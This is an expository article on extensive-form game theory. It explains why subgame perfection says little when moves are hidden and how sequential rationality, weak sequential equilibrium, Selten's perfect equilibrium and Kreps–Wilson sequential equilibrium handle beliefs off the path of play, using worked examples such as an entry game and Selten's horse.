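# Best responses at information sets: extending subgame perfection to games with hidden moves

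## What does subgame perfection require, and why does it say little when moves are hidden?

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which several people or organisations, called players, make choices and the result for each depends on what all of them do. When the choices come one after another, as in chess, bargaining or a firm's decision to enter a market, game theorists draw the situation as a tree and call it a game in extensive form. A solution concept is a rule that picks out the ways of playing that rational players could settle on. The best known is Nash equilibrium, a list of plans, one for each player, such that no player can do better by changing only their own plan.

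In games that unfold over time, a Nash equilibrium can include a foolish plan for a point that play never reaches, because the plan doesn't lower the player's payoff. Subgame-perfect equilibrium, which the economist Reinhard Selten introduced in 1965, rules out such plans when players see every earlier move, but it may not rule out any of them when some moves are hidden.

### Trees, information and plans

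A game tree starts at a single point, the root, and branches at every choice. Each point, called a node, fixes everything that has happened so far, so some authors call it a history. At most nodes a player moves, and at some a random device, such as a shuffled deck, determines the move. At an end node the game stops and each player receives a payoff, a number that measures how much that player likes the outcome. When the outcome depends on chance or randomised play, players compare plans by expected payoff, the average payoff weighted by probability.

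An information set is a set of nodes in the game tree that the player to move cannot tell apart. Bonanno (2015) gives the example of a professor who prints an exam on two colours of paper so that neighbours will not copy from each other. A student who has not studied cannot tell whether the two versions really differ, so the nodes "same questions" and "different questions" form one information set. The student must have the same actions available at both nodes, because different actions would reveal which node had been reached. A game has perfect information if every information set contains just one node, as in chess but not poker.

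A strategy names an action for every information set at which the player might have to move, including those that the player's own earlier choices rule out. The plan for an unreached position matters because it is also what the other players expect would happen there, and the problem with threats arises from those expectations. A behaviour strategy is more general and gives a probability for each action at each information set. A strategy profile is one strategy for each player.

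Perfect recall means that no player forgets what they did or what they knew. Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that, under perfect recall, any probability distribution over a player's complete plans can be replaced by a behaviour strategy that gives the same probabilities over outcomes, whatever the other players do. Behaviour strategies can also be much shorter to describe. A player with two actions at one information set and three actions at each of three others has 54 complete plans, so a distribution over them takes 53 numbers, while a behaviour strategy takes seven.

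### An entry game with everything in view

An entrant can stay out of a market or enter it in one of two ways, A or B. If it enters, the incumbent either fights or accommodates. The table lists the entrant's payoff first. The incumbent has no move after Out, so the two columns are the same there.

| Entrant's move | Incumbent fights | Incumbent accommodates |
|---|---|---|
| Out | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| A | −1, −1 | 3, 0 |
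| B | −1, −1 | 2, 1 |

Suppose that the incumbent sees whether the entrant chose A or B. It then has two information sets of one node each and four plans without randomising. In one Nash equilibrium, the entrant chooses Out and the incumbent plans to fight after either A or B. The entrant would get −1 by entering, and the incumbent gets 2 whatever its plan, because it never has to move. In another equilibrium, the incumbent plans to fight after A and accommodate after B. The entrant then chooses B for a payoff of 2, which suits the incumbent, since it earns 1 after B and only 0 after A. Two more equilibria lead to A.

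Most of these rest on a threat that the incumbent would not want to carry out. After the entrant chooses A, the incumbent gets −1 from fighting and 0 from accommodating. After B, it gets −1 from fighting and 1 from accommodating. An entrant who works this out should ignore the threat.

Selten turned this reasoning into a definition by way of subgames. A subgame is a part of the tree that could stand alone as a game, and it has to meet three conditions:

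1. It starts at a node that forms an information set by itself, so that the player to move there knows exactly where they are.
2. It contains every node that follows the starting node.
3. It cuts no information set: if one node of an information set lies inside, all the others do too.

The whole game counts as a subgame, and any smaller one is a proper subgame. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a strategy profile that is a Nash equilibrium in every subgame. The entry game has two proper subgames, one after A and one after B, each with a single decision by the incumbent. The only equilibrium in each is to accommodate, so the entrant compares payoffs of 0, 3 and 2 and chooses A. Of the four equilibria above, only this one is subgame perfect.

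Under perfect information every decision node starts a subgame, so *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (2022) defines subgame perfection as Nash equilibrium from every node. Backward induction is a quick way to find such an equilibrium, and van Damme's *Strategic Equilibrium* (2002) traces it to Ernst Zermelo's work of 1912. One takes a node whose possible next nodes all have payoffs attached, picks the mover's best action, writes the resulting payoffs on the node, and repeats until reaching the root.

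Selten himself found a game in which the result is hard to accept. A chain store faces a possible entrant in each of several towns, one town after another, and everyone sees what happened earlier. In Bonanno's version, the store earns $5 million in a town that nobody enters, $2 million if it shares the market and nothing if it fights. With two towns, backward induction leads the store to share in both. Fighting the first entrant would be worthwhile if it scared off the second, because 0 + 5 beats 2 + 2. But in the last town there is no later entrant to deter, so the store will share. The last entrant knows this and enters regardless, so an early fight only loses the store $2 million. The same argument applies to any fixed number of towns, yet people who accept every step still expect the store to fight early on.

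Critics blame the assumption that players keep believing in each other's rationality after seeing moves no rational player would make. Philip Reny argues that once a player has made such a move, rationality can no longer be common knowledge, and theories that rely on common knowledge of rationality no longer apply. Robert Aumann disagrees, and has proved that in games with perfect information common knowledge of rationality implies the backward-induction outcome. Other theorists keep the concept and change the game. If there is even a tiny chance that the store truly prefers to fight, and many towns are still to come, the store deters entrants after all. The dispute matters beyond games with perfect information, because Selten's later concept, in which players try to maximise at every information set even after mistakes, keeps the disputed assumption.

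### The same game with the method of entry hidden

Now suppose the incumbent learns that the entrant has come in, but not whether it played A or B. The payoffs stay the same. The nodes after A and B now form one information set, where the incumbent makes a single choice between fighting and accommodating.

Neither node can start a subgame any longer, because neither is alone in its information set. Only the root can, so the whole game is the only subgame. Subgame perfection then reduces to Nash equilibrium, and (Out, Fight) is subgame perfect. The entrant gets 0 by staying out and would get −1 from either way of entering, since the incumbent plans to fight. The incumbent gets 2 whether it plans to fight or accommodate, since the entrant stays out.

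But fighting is worse than accommodating at both nodes, by 1 after A and by 2 after B, so the incumbent should accommodate even without knowing which node it is at. The Nash condition does not rule out fighting because it evaluates the plan from the start of the game, where entry has probability zero and planning to fight does not affect the incumbent's expected payoff. Bonanno shows the same thing in a three-player game, where the bad action is strictly dominated as a choice once play has reached the information set, but not as a strategy, which the player plans beforehand.

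The threat to fight need not be certain. If the incumbent fights with probability *q*, entering by A gives the entrant an expected payoff of 3(1 − *q*) − *q* = 3 − 4*q*, which is zero or less whenever *q* is at least 3/4. For every such *q*, there is an equilibrium in which the entrant stays out. All of these equilibria are subgame perfect, as is the sensible one in which the entrant chooses A and the incumbent accommodates.

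The incumbent has the same incentives in both versions, but the difference in its information is enough to stop subgame perfection from ruling out any equilibria. A small amount of hidden information can have the same effect in a large game. Bonanno gives an example with three envelopes that contain $100, $200 and $300. Each of two players receives one at random. Player 1 looks inside hers and may propose a swap, which Player 2 accepts or refuses without having looked inside his. The game has no proper subgame, since Player 1 never knows which envelope Player 2 holds. All six of its equilibria without randomising are therefore subgame perfect, including two in which Player 1 offers to swap the $300 envelope, which is harmless only because Player 2 always refuses.

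Subgame perfection can still restrict play when some moves are hidden. *Multistage Game Models and Delay Supergames* (Selten 1994) analyses multistage games, in which players choose simultaneously within each stage but learn everything about that stage before the next one begins. For example, firms might first choose production capacities and then, knowing all the capacities, set prices. Each new stage starts a subgame, so subgame perfection requires equilibrium play from that stage on. It restricts play less when something stays hidden as the game continues, such as a private card or a way of entering the market that the incumbent never sees before it responds.

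The obvious fix is to require a sensible choice at every information set, whether or not a subgame starts there. This is easy in the entry game because one action is better at both nodes. But if a single payoff is changed so that fighting is the better reply to B, the incumbent's best action depends on how likely it thinks each node is. Van Damme notes that the requirement makes sense only where the expected payoff from that point on is well defined. This is always true at a single node, but at a larger information set the player needs probabilities over the nodes, which can't be calculated from the strategies if they give entry probability zero.

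### Selten's two definitions of "perfect"

Selten's 1965 paper, written in German, is about an oligopoly (a market with a few sellers) in which demand adjusts slowly to price. The model had many equilibria, and Selten needed a way to choose among them. According to van Damme, Selten argued for requiring an equilibrium in every subgame because once players reach a subgame, the rest of the game no longer matters strategically, so any agreement they would keep without enforcement must also be one they would keep in each subgame.

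Selten at first called the equilibria that meet this condition simply "perfect". He meant the definition to rule out plans for out-of-equilibrium behaviour in subgames that are never reached, but unreached parts of a game need not be subgames, and the definition did not solve the problem there. "In retrospect the earlier use of the word 'perfect' was premature," he wrote ten years later in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*. He renamed the old concept "subgame perfect" and kept "perfect" for a stricter one, which assumes small probabilities of mistakes so that play can reach every information set. Every perfect equilibrium in the new sense is subgame perfect, but some subgame-perfect equilibria are not perfect.

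### What subgame perfection delivers under perfect information

Subgame perfection is appealing partly because it is easy to work with. It has four convenient properties in finite games with perfect information, but an extension to games with hidden moves may not keep them all.

An analyst can solve a subgame without knowing how the players reached it or what they would have done elsewhere, because the payoffs that a strategy profile yields within the subgame depend only on what the profile prescribes there. In a game from Bonanno's book, two players take turns adding a number from 1 to 10 to a running total, and whoever brings it to 100 wins. A player who faces a total of 89 loses if the opponent plays well, whatever the earlier moves were.

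Backward induction finds a solution in one pass from the end. In the adding game, if a player faces 78, the opponent can make them face 89 next. The same reasoning works back through 67, 56, 45, 34, 23 and 12 to 1, so the player who moves first should start with 1. Drawing only the first four moves of this tree would take about 10,000 nodes. The entry game is small enough to solve either by backward induction, which visits three decision nodes, or by checking all twelve profiles of complete plans.

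To verify that a strategy profile is subgame perfect, it is enough to check one-shot deviations, which change a player's action at a single node and keep the rest of the plan. Suppose a player has a better plan from some node onward. Since the tree is finite, there is a node where the two plans differ but after which they agree. If the new action raises the player's payoff from that node on, it is a profitable one-shot deviation. If it does not, restoring the original action leaves the better plan at least as good and reduces by one the number of nodes where the plans differ. Repeating this step must eventually produce a profitable one-shot deviation, because otherwise it would turn the better plan into the original without ever making it worse, which is impossible.

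Finally, the solution is unique for generic payoffs, meaning all payoffs except special cases such as exact ties. In one of Bonanno's examples, Player 1 can end the game early with a payoff of 2 or hand the move to Player 2. Player 2 can then stop, which gives Player 1 a payoff of 3 and Player 2 a payoff of 1, or continue and let Player 1 choose between two actions. Both actions give Player 1 a payoff of 1, but one gives Player 2 a payoff of 2 and the other gives 0. If Player 1 would choose the action that is better for Player 2, Player 2 continues, so Player 1 does better to end the game early and get 2. If Player 1 would choose the other action, Player 2 stops, so Player 1 hands over the move and gets 3. A slight change to one of the tied payoffs leaves only one solution. In the hidden entry game, by contrast, both outcomes, staying out and entering by A, survive small changes to every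 payoff in the table.

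## What is a best response at an information set?

If the strategies never lead play to an information set, they don't determine the probabilities that the player there needs to assign to its nodes. The usual solution is to include those probabilities in the equilibrium.

A belief system assigns to every information set a probability distribution over its nodes. This distribution describes what the player to move would believe about earlier moves if play reached that set. An assessment is a strategy profile together with a belief system. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Sequential Equilibria*, required every decision to be "part of an optimal strategy for the remainder of the game", so they needed beliefs at every information set, including those that play would not reach under the strategy profile.

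### The expected payoff at an information set

Take an information set *I* and the player who moves there. Write μ(*h*) for the probability that this player's belief gives to node *h*. Write *V*(*h*) for the player's expected payoff if play starts at *h* and everyone follows the strategy profile from then on. The player's expected payoff at *I* is

*U*(*I*) = Σ μ(*h*) × *V*(*h*), summed over all nodes *h* in *I*.

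*V*(*h*) is itself an average over the end nodes that can follow *h*. The probability of an end node is the product of the probabilities of all the moves that lead to it from *h*, including chance moves.

In an example from Bonanno, a player thinks two nodes are equally likely. A risky action pays 3 at one node and 0 at the other, while a safe action pays 1 at both. The player plans to take the risky action with probability 1/5. This plan is worth 1/5 × 3 + 4/5 × 1 = 7/5 at the first node and 4/5 at the second, so *U*(*I*) is 11/10. Taking the risky action for certain would give 3/2, so the plan is not a best response at this information set.

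The formula doesn't include the probability of reaching *I*, so in the hidden entry game *U*(*I*) measures the payoff lost by fighting once the entrant has come in, however unlikely entry was.

An assessment is sequentially rational if, at every information set *I*, the player who moves there has no other plan with a higher *U*(*I*), given the beliefs at *I* and the other players' strategies. The beliefs stay fixed because they concern moves that have already happened. The player can change the action at *I* and any of their later actions together, because checking one action at a time can miss a gain that requires two changes.

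In the hidden entry game, accommodating is better than fighting at both of the incumbent's nodes, so it gives a higher *U*(*I*) under any belief. Every equilibrium in which the incumbent fights with positive probability therefore fails the test.

Slantchev (2008), in *Game Theory*, has a similar case in which Player 2 cannot see the result of a chance move. Player 1 receives either a game theory reference or a *Star Trek* manual, wraps it and decides whether to offer it to Player 2. She is taking a game theory course, so she gets 1 from accepting the reference and 0 from refusing it. With the manual, she gets 0 from accepting and −1 from refusing. In one Nash equilibrium, Player 1 never offers a gift because Player 2 would refuse it, which would humiliate him. But if Player 2 assigns probability *q* to the reference, her expected payoff is *q* from accepting and *q* − 1 from refusing, so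 accepting is her best response for every *q*.

### Weak sequential equilibrium

Sequential rationality alone permits absurd beliefs, such as an incumbent being sure that the entrant played B when the entrant's strategy is to play A. Game theorists therefore also require beliefs to follow Bayes' rule. At an information set on the path of play, the probability a player assigns to a node must equal the probability that play reaches that node divided by the probability that play reaches the set. If Player 1 plays *a* with probability 1/8, *b* with probability 3/8, and otherwise does something that Player 2 can distinguish from both, then a Player 2 who knows only that it was *a* or *b* must assign them probabilities 1/4 and 3/4.

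A weak sequential equilibrium is a sequentially rational assessment whose beliefs follow Bayes' rule at every information set on the equilibrium path. It permits any beliefs off that path. Graham (2011), in *Assessment Equilibria*, calls it weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium, one of several names for the concept. Bonanno notes that every finite game has at least one such equilibrium and that the strategies in any such equilibrium form a Nash equilibrium.

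### What carries over from subgame perfection

When every information set is a single node, the only possible belief gives that node probability 1, so *U*(*I*) is *V*(*h*). Sequential rationality then requires the mover's remaining plan to be a best response at every node. Subgame perfection looks more demanding because it requires a best response from every player in the subgame, not just the one who moves first.

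The two conditions still agree. Consider any other player in the subgame and the nodes where that player might move for the first time. The probability of reaching each node depends only on other players and chance, and the player's remaining plan is already optimal there, so no other plan can raise the player's average payoff from the start of the subgame. Under perfect information, then, a strategy profile is sequentially rational exactly when it is subgame perfect.

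The same averaging argument shows how sequential rationality relates to Nash equilibrium when moves are hidden. Suppose beliefs follow Bayes' rule on the path, and the optimality condition applies only at information sets on the path. With perfect recall, a player's expected payoff at the start of the game is a weighted sum of *U*(*I*) over the information sets where that player might move first, plus a term for plays in which the player never moves. The weights are the probabilities of reaching those sets, which the player's own plan cannot change. Sets that play never reaches have weight zero, so a plan that is optimal at every set with positive weight is optimal for the game as a whole.

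Conversely, in a Nash equilibrium each player's strategy is a best response at every information set on the path. If a player could do better from one of these sets, they could switch to the better plan there and leave the rest of their strategy unchanged. This would raise their expected payoff at the start by the improvement times the probability of reaching the set, so the original profile would not be a Nash equilibrium.

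A strategy profile is a Nash equilibrium exactly when, for some belief system that satisfies Bayes' rule on the path of play, every player's plan is optimal at the information sets on that path. Cao and Dang (2025), in *A Characterization of Nash Equilibrium in Behavioral Strategies through Local Sequential Rationality*, credit this necessary and sufficient condition to the textbook by Andreu Mas-Colell, Michael Whinston and Jerry Green. Sequential rationality also requires plans to be optimal at every other information set.

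Requiring a best response at every information set therefore adds nothing when a Nash equilibrium already reaches them all, as Slantchev points out. Definitions also need care. An appendix to the full version of *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2026) credits weak sequential equilibrium to Roger Myerson, but requires optimal play only at information sets on the path. Under that definition, the concept is just Nash equilibrium with beliefs added, and the incumbent's threat to fight can again be part of an equilibrium.

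### Selten's horse

Selten's horse is a three-player game that takes its name from the look of its tree. Player 1 moves across or down. If he moves across, Player 2 also chooses between across and down, and across ends the game. If either of them moves down, Player 3 chooses left or right without knowing which of them did it. Graham uses these payoffs:

| Course of play | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
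|---|---|---|---|
| 1 across, 2 across | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 1 down, 3 left | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 down, 3 right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 across, 2 down, 3 left | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 1 across, 2 down, 3 right | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The game has no proper subgame. Player 2 knows which node she is at when she moves, but the part of the tree that starts there contains only one of the two nodes in Player 3's information set. Subgame perfection therefore reduces to Nash equilibrium again.

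The game has two Nash equilibria in which no player randomises. In one, Player 1 moves down, Player 2 would move across, and Player 3 goes left. Player 1 gets 4 and would get only 3 by moving across. Player 3 gets 4 and would get 1 from going right. Player 2 never moves, so her plan can't affect her payoff of 4.

But suppose Player 1 did move across. Given that Player 3 goes left, Player 2 would get 5 from moving down and 3 from moving across, so her plan to move across is not a best response at her node. This conclusion requires no theory of beliefs, because her information set is a single node. The Nash equilibrium depends on this plan, because if she planned to move down, Player 1 would move across and get 5. The same reasoning rules out a family of equilibria in which Player 2 randomises. Player 1 is content to move down as long as Player 2 would move across with probability at least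 1/2, but when Player 3 goes left, it is a mistake for Player 2 to move across with any positive probability.

In the other equilibrium, Players 1 and 2 both move across and Player 3 would go right. Player 3's information set is off the path, so whether his plan is optimal depends on his belief. Let *p* be the probability he assigns to Player 1 having moved down. His expected payoff is 4*p* from left and *p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 − *p* from right, so right is optimal when *p* is at most 2/5. Given that Player 3 would go right, Player 2 gets 3 from across and 2 from down, and Player 1 gets 3 from across and 1 from down. Each player's plan is therefore optimal, and any *p* up to 2/5 gives a weak sequential equilibrium.

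Graham shows that a larger *p* doesn't work. Player 3 would have to go left, so Player 2 would move down, and Player 1 would move across to get 5 instead of 4. Play would then always reach Player 3 through Player 2, so *p* would have to be 0 by Bayes' rule. The only remaining outcome is that Players 1 and 2 both move across.

### When the belief decides

In the entry and gift games, one action was best under every belief. No action is best under every belief in the next game, which comes from *Agnostic Sequential Rationality* (Milchtaich, 2023). Player 1 chooses Out, L or R. Out ends the game with payoffs of 1 for him and 2 for Player 2. If he plays L or R, Player 2 learns that he did not take Out, but not which of the other two he played, and she answers *l* or *r*. The table lists Player 1's payoff first.

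| Player 1's move | Player 2 answers *l* | Player 2 answers *r* |
|---|---|---|
| L | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| R | 2, 0 | 0, 1 |

Player 2 wants to match Player 1's move, while Player 1 only cares about getting the answer *l*. If Player 2 assigns probability *b* to L, her expected payoff is *b* from *l* and 1 − *b* from *r*. So *l* is optimal exactly when *b* is at least 1/2, and *r* exactly when *b* is at most 1/2.

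Suppose Player 1's strategy is Out. If Player 2 would think R at least as likely as L if she had to move, she can plan to answer *r*. Player 1 would then get 0 from L or R, so Out is better for him, and the assessment is a weak sequential equilibrium. If she would think L more likely, she must plan to answer *l*. Player 1 would then get 2 from L or R, so Out is not a best response.

Whether Out survives therefore depends on Player 2's beliefs about a move that Player 1 never makes. In another equilibrium, Player 1 plays L and Player 2 answers *l*. Player 2's information set is then on the equilibrium path, so Bayes' rule gives *b* = 1.

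L and R give Player 1 the same payoff for each response by Player 2, so the payoffs give no reason to think one deviation from Out more likely than the other. Milchtaich objects that analysts in effect choose such beliefs much as they choose strategies, but without having to justify them in the same way. An equilibrium strategy is self-enforcing because a player gains nothing by departing from it, but no similar argument supports a belief about a position that nobody reaches. The objection matters for the outcome only when Player 1 might gain by leaving Out. If Out gave him more than 2, he would choose it whatever Player 2 believed.

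On the path, strategies and beliefs depend on each other in a circle. Bonanno works through a game in which chance picks situation *s* with probability 1/4 or *t* with probability 3/4, and only Player 1 sees which. She can stop, for a payoff of 1 in *s* or 2 in *t*, or pass the move to Player 2, who chooses E or F without knowing the situation. After E, Player 1 gets 2 in *s* and 3 in *t*, and after F she gets nothing. Player 2 prefers F in *s*, by 3 to 0, and E in *t*, by 1 to 0. Player 1 has four plans without randomising:

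- She passes only in *t*. Player 2 must then be sure of *t* and choose E. But Player 1 would get 2 by passing in *s*, against 1 for stopping, so this is not an equilibrium.
- She passes only in *s*. Player 2 must be sure of *s* and choose F, which leaves Player 1 with 0 instead of the 1 she could have had by stopping.
- She passes in both. Player 2 learns nothing and believes 1/4 and 3/4, so E and F are both worth 3/4 to her and she is willing to randomise. Passing pays Player 1 in both situations as long as the probability of E is at least 2/3, so this gives an equilibrium for every such probability.
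- She stops in both. Player 2's information set is now off the path and her belief is free. If she gives *s* a probability of at least 1/4, she can plan to choose F, and Player 1 does well to stop.

For the plans in which Player 1 passes in at least one situation, her strategy determines the belief, which either supports or refutes that strategy. The analyst has to pick a belief only for the last plan.

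### One player's reply, not an equilibrium

Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman (2026), in *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, describe sequential rationality as the "natural extension of subgame perfection" and explain it informally as a Nash equilibrium at each player's information set. Their formal definition is a narrower condition on one player's reply, because it varies the strategy of the player who moves at the set and holds everyone else's fixed.

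A Nash equilibrium from an information set onwards requires a game that starts there, and in general there isn't one. All the players in a subgame can take the same starting node as given. At an information set with several nodes, the mover has a probability distribution over the starting positions, but other players may have a different one. After Player 1 plays R in the game with Out, he knows that he played R, while Player 2 may think L is more likely, in which case no single set of starting probabilities describes both players' beliefs. Slantchev calls the information set and everything after it a "continuation game", but the name is a little misleading because another player's information set may lie partly inside it and partly outside.

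Selten's horse shows that this can change the answer, even where the mover is sure of her position. In the equilibrium that failed, Player 1 moves down and Player 3 goes left. If Player 1 unexpectedly moves across, Player 2 knows it. If she then moves down, Player 3 can't tell that Player 1 moved across. He still believes that Player 1 moved down, so he goes left and gets 0, and Player 2 gets 5. Moving down is her best response because Player 3 is mistaken about what Player 1 did.

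Now suppose the tree from Player 2's node onwards were a separate game. Player 3 would know that Player 2 had moved down, and he would go right, for 2 instead of 0. Player 2 would get 2 from moving down and 3 from moving across. In an equilibrium of this game she therefore moves across, which sequential rationality rules out for her when Player 3 goes left.

Even when a node starts a subgame, the players' individual best replies need not form an equilibrium of that subgame. In one of Bonanno's examples, Player 2 makes a choice in a subgame that play never reaches, and Player 3 replies without seeing it. Player 3's reply is optimal given his belief that Player 2 made a different choice from the one in her strategy. Weak sequential equilibrium allows this belief because his information set is off the equilibrium path. The concept can therefore accept a profile that subgame perfection rejects.

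## Which beliefs are allowed where play never goes?

Bayes' rule cannot determine beliefs off the path of play, because it would require dividing zero by zero. Weak sequential equilibrium allows any beliefs there, so it can permit the kind of non-credible threat that subgame perfection rules out.

### A belief that contradicts a known strategy

*Game Theory, Spring 2024, Lecture # 7* (Larionov, 2024) shows this with a three-player game. Player 1 chooses L, which ends the game, or R. After R, Player 2 chooses T or B, and then Player 3 chooses *l* or *r* without seeing Player 2's choice.

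| Course of play | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| R, T, *l* | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| R, T, *r* | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| R, B, *l* | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| R, B, *r* | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The part of the tree after R is a proper subgame, because Player 2 knows where she is and both of Player 3's nodes come after her move. In this subgame, T gives Player 2 a payoff of 1 and B gives her at least 2, so she plays B and Player 3 answers *r*. Player 1 can then get 3 from R, so (R, B, *r*) is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium.

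In the profile (L, B, *l*), suppose Player 3 would assign probability μ to T if his information set were reached. Then *l* is worth 2μ + (1 − μ) = 1 + μ to him and *r* is worth μ + 3(1 − μ) = 3 − 2μ, so *l* is optimal whenever μ is at least 2/3. If he plays *l*, Player 1 gets 2 from L and would get only 1 from R, and Player 2's best response would be B. Player 3's information set is off the path, so he may hold any belief, including one with μ at least 2/3, and the profile is a weak sequential equilibrium.

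Player 3's belief that Player 2 probably played T makes no sense, though. Player 2's strategy is to play B for certain, and Player 1's unexpected R is no evidence about what Player 2 did afterwards. Sequential rationality alone removed the incumbent's threat in the hidden entry game. It does not remove Player 3's threat to answer *l*, because *l* is a best response to a belief that nobody has reason to hold. A solution concept therefore has to restrict beliefs too. One way is to set rules for updating beliefs after an unexpected move. Selten's earlier way was to suppose that players sometimes make mistakes, so that every information set is reached with positive probability.

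### Perfect equilibrium

In Selten's model, as van Damme sets it out, a player at any information set may suffer from "momentary insanity" with a small probability ε. The player then picks an action from some distribution σ that gives every available action a positive probability. Someone who intends to choose action *c* with probability *s*(*c*) therefore ends up choosing it with probability

(1 − ε) × *s*(*c*) + ε × σ(*c*).

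Both ε and σ can differ between information sets, but ε does not depend on the intended action, and lapses at different information sets are independent.

Every information set now has a positive probability of being reached, so Bayes' rule works everywhere. The players' intended choices form an equilibrium of this perturbed game if each is the best one available at its information set, given that everybody might lapse at the others. Selten analysed the choice at each information set as if a separate agent with the player's payoffs made it, and in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* he called this representation the agent normal form. A strategy profile is a perfect equilibrium if it is the limit of such equilibria for at least one sequence of lapse probabilities that shrinks to zero, though not necessarily for every such sequence.

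In the three-player game, suppose Player 2 intends B but plays T by mistake with probability 1/100. Player 3 then expects 1.01 from *l* and 2.98 from *r*. He would intend *l* only if Player 2 played T by mistake at least two-thirds of the time, but the definition requires the probability of mistakes to approach zero. So (L, B, *l*) is not a perfect equilibrium.

Every finite game with perfect recall has a perfect equilibrium. Each perturbed game has an equilibrium by Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which is also used to prove that Nash equilibria exist. The set of all strategy profiles is closed and bounded, so as the lapses shrink, some sequence of these equilibria converges, and its limit is a perfect equilibrium.

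### Consistency and sequential equilibrium

Kreps and Wilson kept the mistakes but used them only to produce beliefs. Call a strategy profile fully mixed if it gives every action at every information set a positive probability. Beliefs for a given profile then come from three steps:

1. Choose a sequence of fully mixed profiles that converges to the given profile.
2. For each profile in the sequence, calculate the belief at every information set by Bayes' rule, which always works because every set has positive probability.
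3. Take the limit of these beliefs.

An assessment is consistent if some sequence produces its beliefs in this way. A sequential equilibrium is an assessment that is both consistent and sequentially rational, so the players' plans must be optimal against the original strategies, given the limiting beliefs. In a perfect equilibrium, the plans must also be optimal against the strategies in the sequence, which include small mistakes.

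For (L, B, *l*), let Player 1 play L with probability *p*, which tends to 1, and let Player 2 play T with probability *q*, which tends to 0. Play reaches Player 3's two nodes with probabilities (1 − *p*)*q* and (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). His belief in T is

μ = (1 − *p*)*q* / [(1 − *p*)*q* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)] = *q*.

The probability of Player 1's mistake appears in every term and cancels, however small it is. If Player 1 slips once in 1,000 games and Player 2 once in 100, then in 100,000 games R is followed by T once and by B 99 times, so Player 3 gives T a probability of 1%. In the limit he is certain of B. He must then plan *r*, which gives him a payoff of 3 instead of 1, and Player 1 does better to play R. This rules out the bad equilibrium for every choice of sequence.

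The method is much less strict when the competing explanations are different moves by one player. In the earlier game, Player 1 chooses Out, L or R, and Player 2 learns only that he did not choose Out. Suppose that his strategy is Out. Any belief *b* in L strictly between 0 and 1 is consistent, because he could play L by mistake with probability *b*/*n* and R with probability (1 − *b*)/*n*. As *n* grows, both probabilities go to zero while Player 2's belief stays at *b*. For *b* = 0, mistakes with probability 1/*n*² for L and 1/*n* for R give her a belief in L of 1/(1 + *n*), which goes to zero, and swapping the two probabilities covers *b* = 1. Consistency therefore rules out no belief in this case, and the equilibrium in which Player 1 stays out for fear of the answer *r* is sequential.

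Consistency prevents two players with the same information from holding different beliefs. If a third player also learned only that Player 1 had not chosen Out, Players 2 and 3 would calculate the same belief from any fully mixed profile, so their beliefs must also be equal in the limit. *Symbolic Computation of Sequential Equilibria* (2024) has examples in which beliefs at two information sets must coincide for this reason.

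Every finite game with perfect recall has a sequential equilibrium, because every perfect equilibrium is one when combined with the beliefs that its sequence of mistakes generates. Van Damme reports that the two concepts select the same strategies for almost all payoffs; they differ over dominated actions. Fully mixed strategies matter less for sequential equilibrium than its definition suggests. *Sequential Equilibria in a Class of Infinite Extensive Form Games* (2026), building on work by Roger Myerson and Philip Reny, characterises the strategies of sequential equilibria in finite games as limits of profiles that reach every information set and come ever closer to optimal play at each one. These profiles may give some actions probability zero.

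Every sequential equilibrium is also subgame perfect, by the same cancellation as in the three-player game. A subgame never splits an information set, so play can reach the nodes of any information set inside it only through the subgame's starting node. Along a fully mixed sequence, the probability of each node is the probability of reaching the start of the subgame times the probability of getting from there to the node. The first factor is the same for every node in the information set, so it cancels in Bayes' rule. In the limit, at every information set that play reaches once the subgame starts, the players' beliefs are those Bayes' rule would give if the subgame were the whole game. Plans that are optimal under those beliefs form a Nash equilibrium of the subgame, by the same averaging argument that connects on-path beliefs with Nash equilibrium in a whole game.

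The converse is false, as the hidden entry game shows. Sequential equilibrium therefore fixes the defect in weak sequential equilibrium while keeping what that concept added to subgame perfection.

### Consistency without sequences

Few people like the definition of consistency. Showing that an assessment is consistent means guessing a sequence that works, and showing that it is inconsistent means ruling out infinitely many sequences. *A Characterization of Sequential Equilibrium through ε-Perfect γ-Sequential Equilibrium* (Cao and Dang, 2025) reports that Kreps himself later suspected the definition hid many problems, and that the textbook by Martin Osborne and Ariel Rubinstein treats it as an opaque technical assumption.

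Streufert (2007), in *Characterizing Consistency with Monomials*, replaces the sequence with a single label for each action, of the form *c* × *n*^*e*, where *c* is a positive number and *e* is zero or a negative whole number. An action with *e* = 0 has probability *c* in the strategy. An action with a negative exponent has probability zero, and a lower exponent means the action is more remote. Multiplying the labels along the path to a node gives the node its own coefficient and exponent. The belief at an information set divides the probability among the nodes with the highest exponent, in proportion to their coefficients. Streufert proves that an assessment is consistent exactly when some labelling produces it.

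His example is a parent who has put identical twin girls to bed. Each girl either sleeps or giggles. If the parent hears noise, the parent has to choose a punishment without knowing whether it came from the first girl, the second girl or both. Each girl's strategy is to sleep, so sleeping has the label 1. The table shows two ways to label giggling.

| Source of the noise | Giggling is *n*⁻² for the first girl, *n*⁻¹ for the second | Giggling is *n*⁻¹ for each girl |
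|---|---|---|
| First girl alone | *n*⁻² | *n*⁻¹ |
| Second girl alone | *n*⁻¹ | *n*⁻¹ |
| Both girls | *n*⁻³ | *n*⁻² |
| Parent's belief | The second girl, for certain | 1/2 for each girl alone |

No labelling lets the parent believe that both girls giggled. Giggling has a negative exponent for each girl, so the product for both is always lower than for either alone. Weak sequential equilibrium would allow this belief, and proving from the original definition that consistency forbids it is harder than using labellings.

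The exponents also exposed a mistake in a proof by Kreps and Wilson. They had ranked nodes by how remote their probabilities were, and needed a ranking in which a node's remoteness is the sum of the remoteness of the actions leading to it, but they did not prove that such a ranking exists. Some of their main theorems depended on this step, including the result that perfect and sequential equilibria nearly coincide. Streufert supplied the missing argument.

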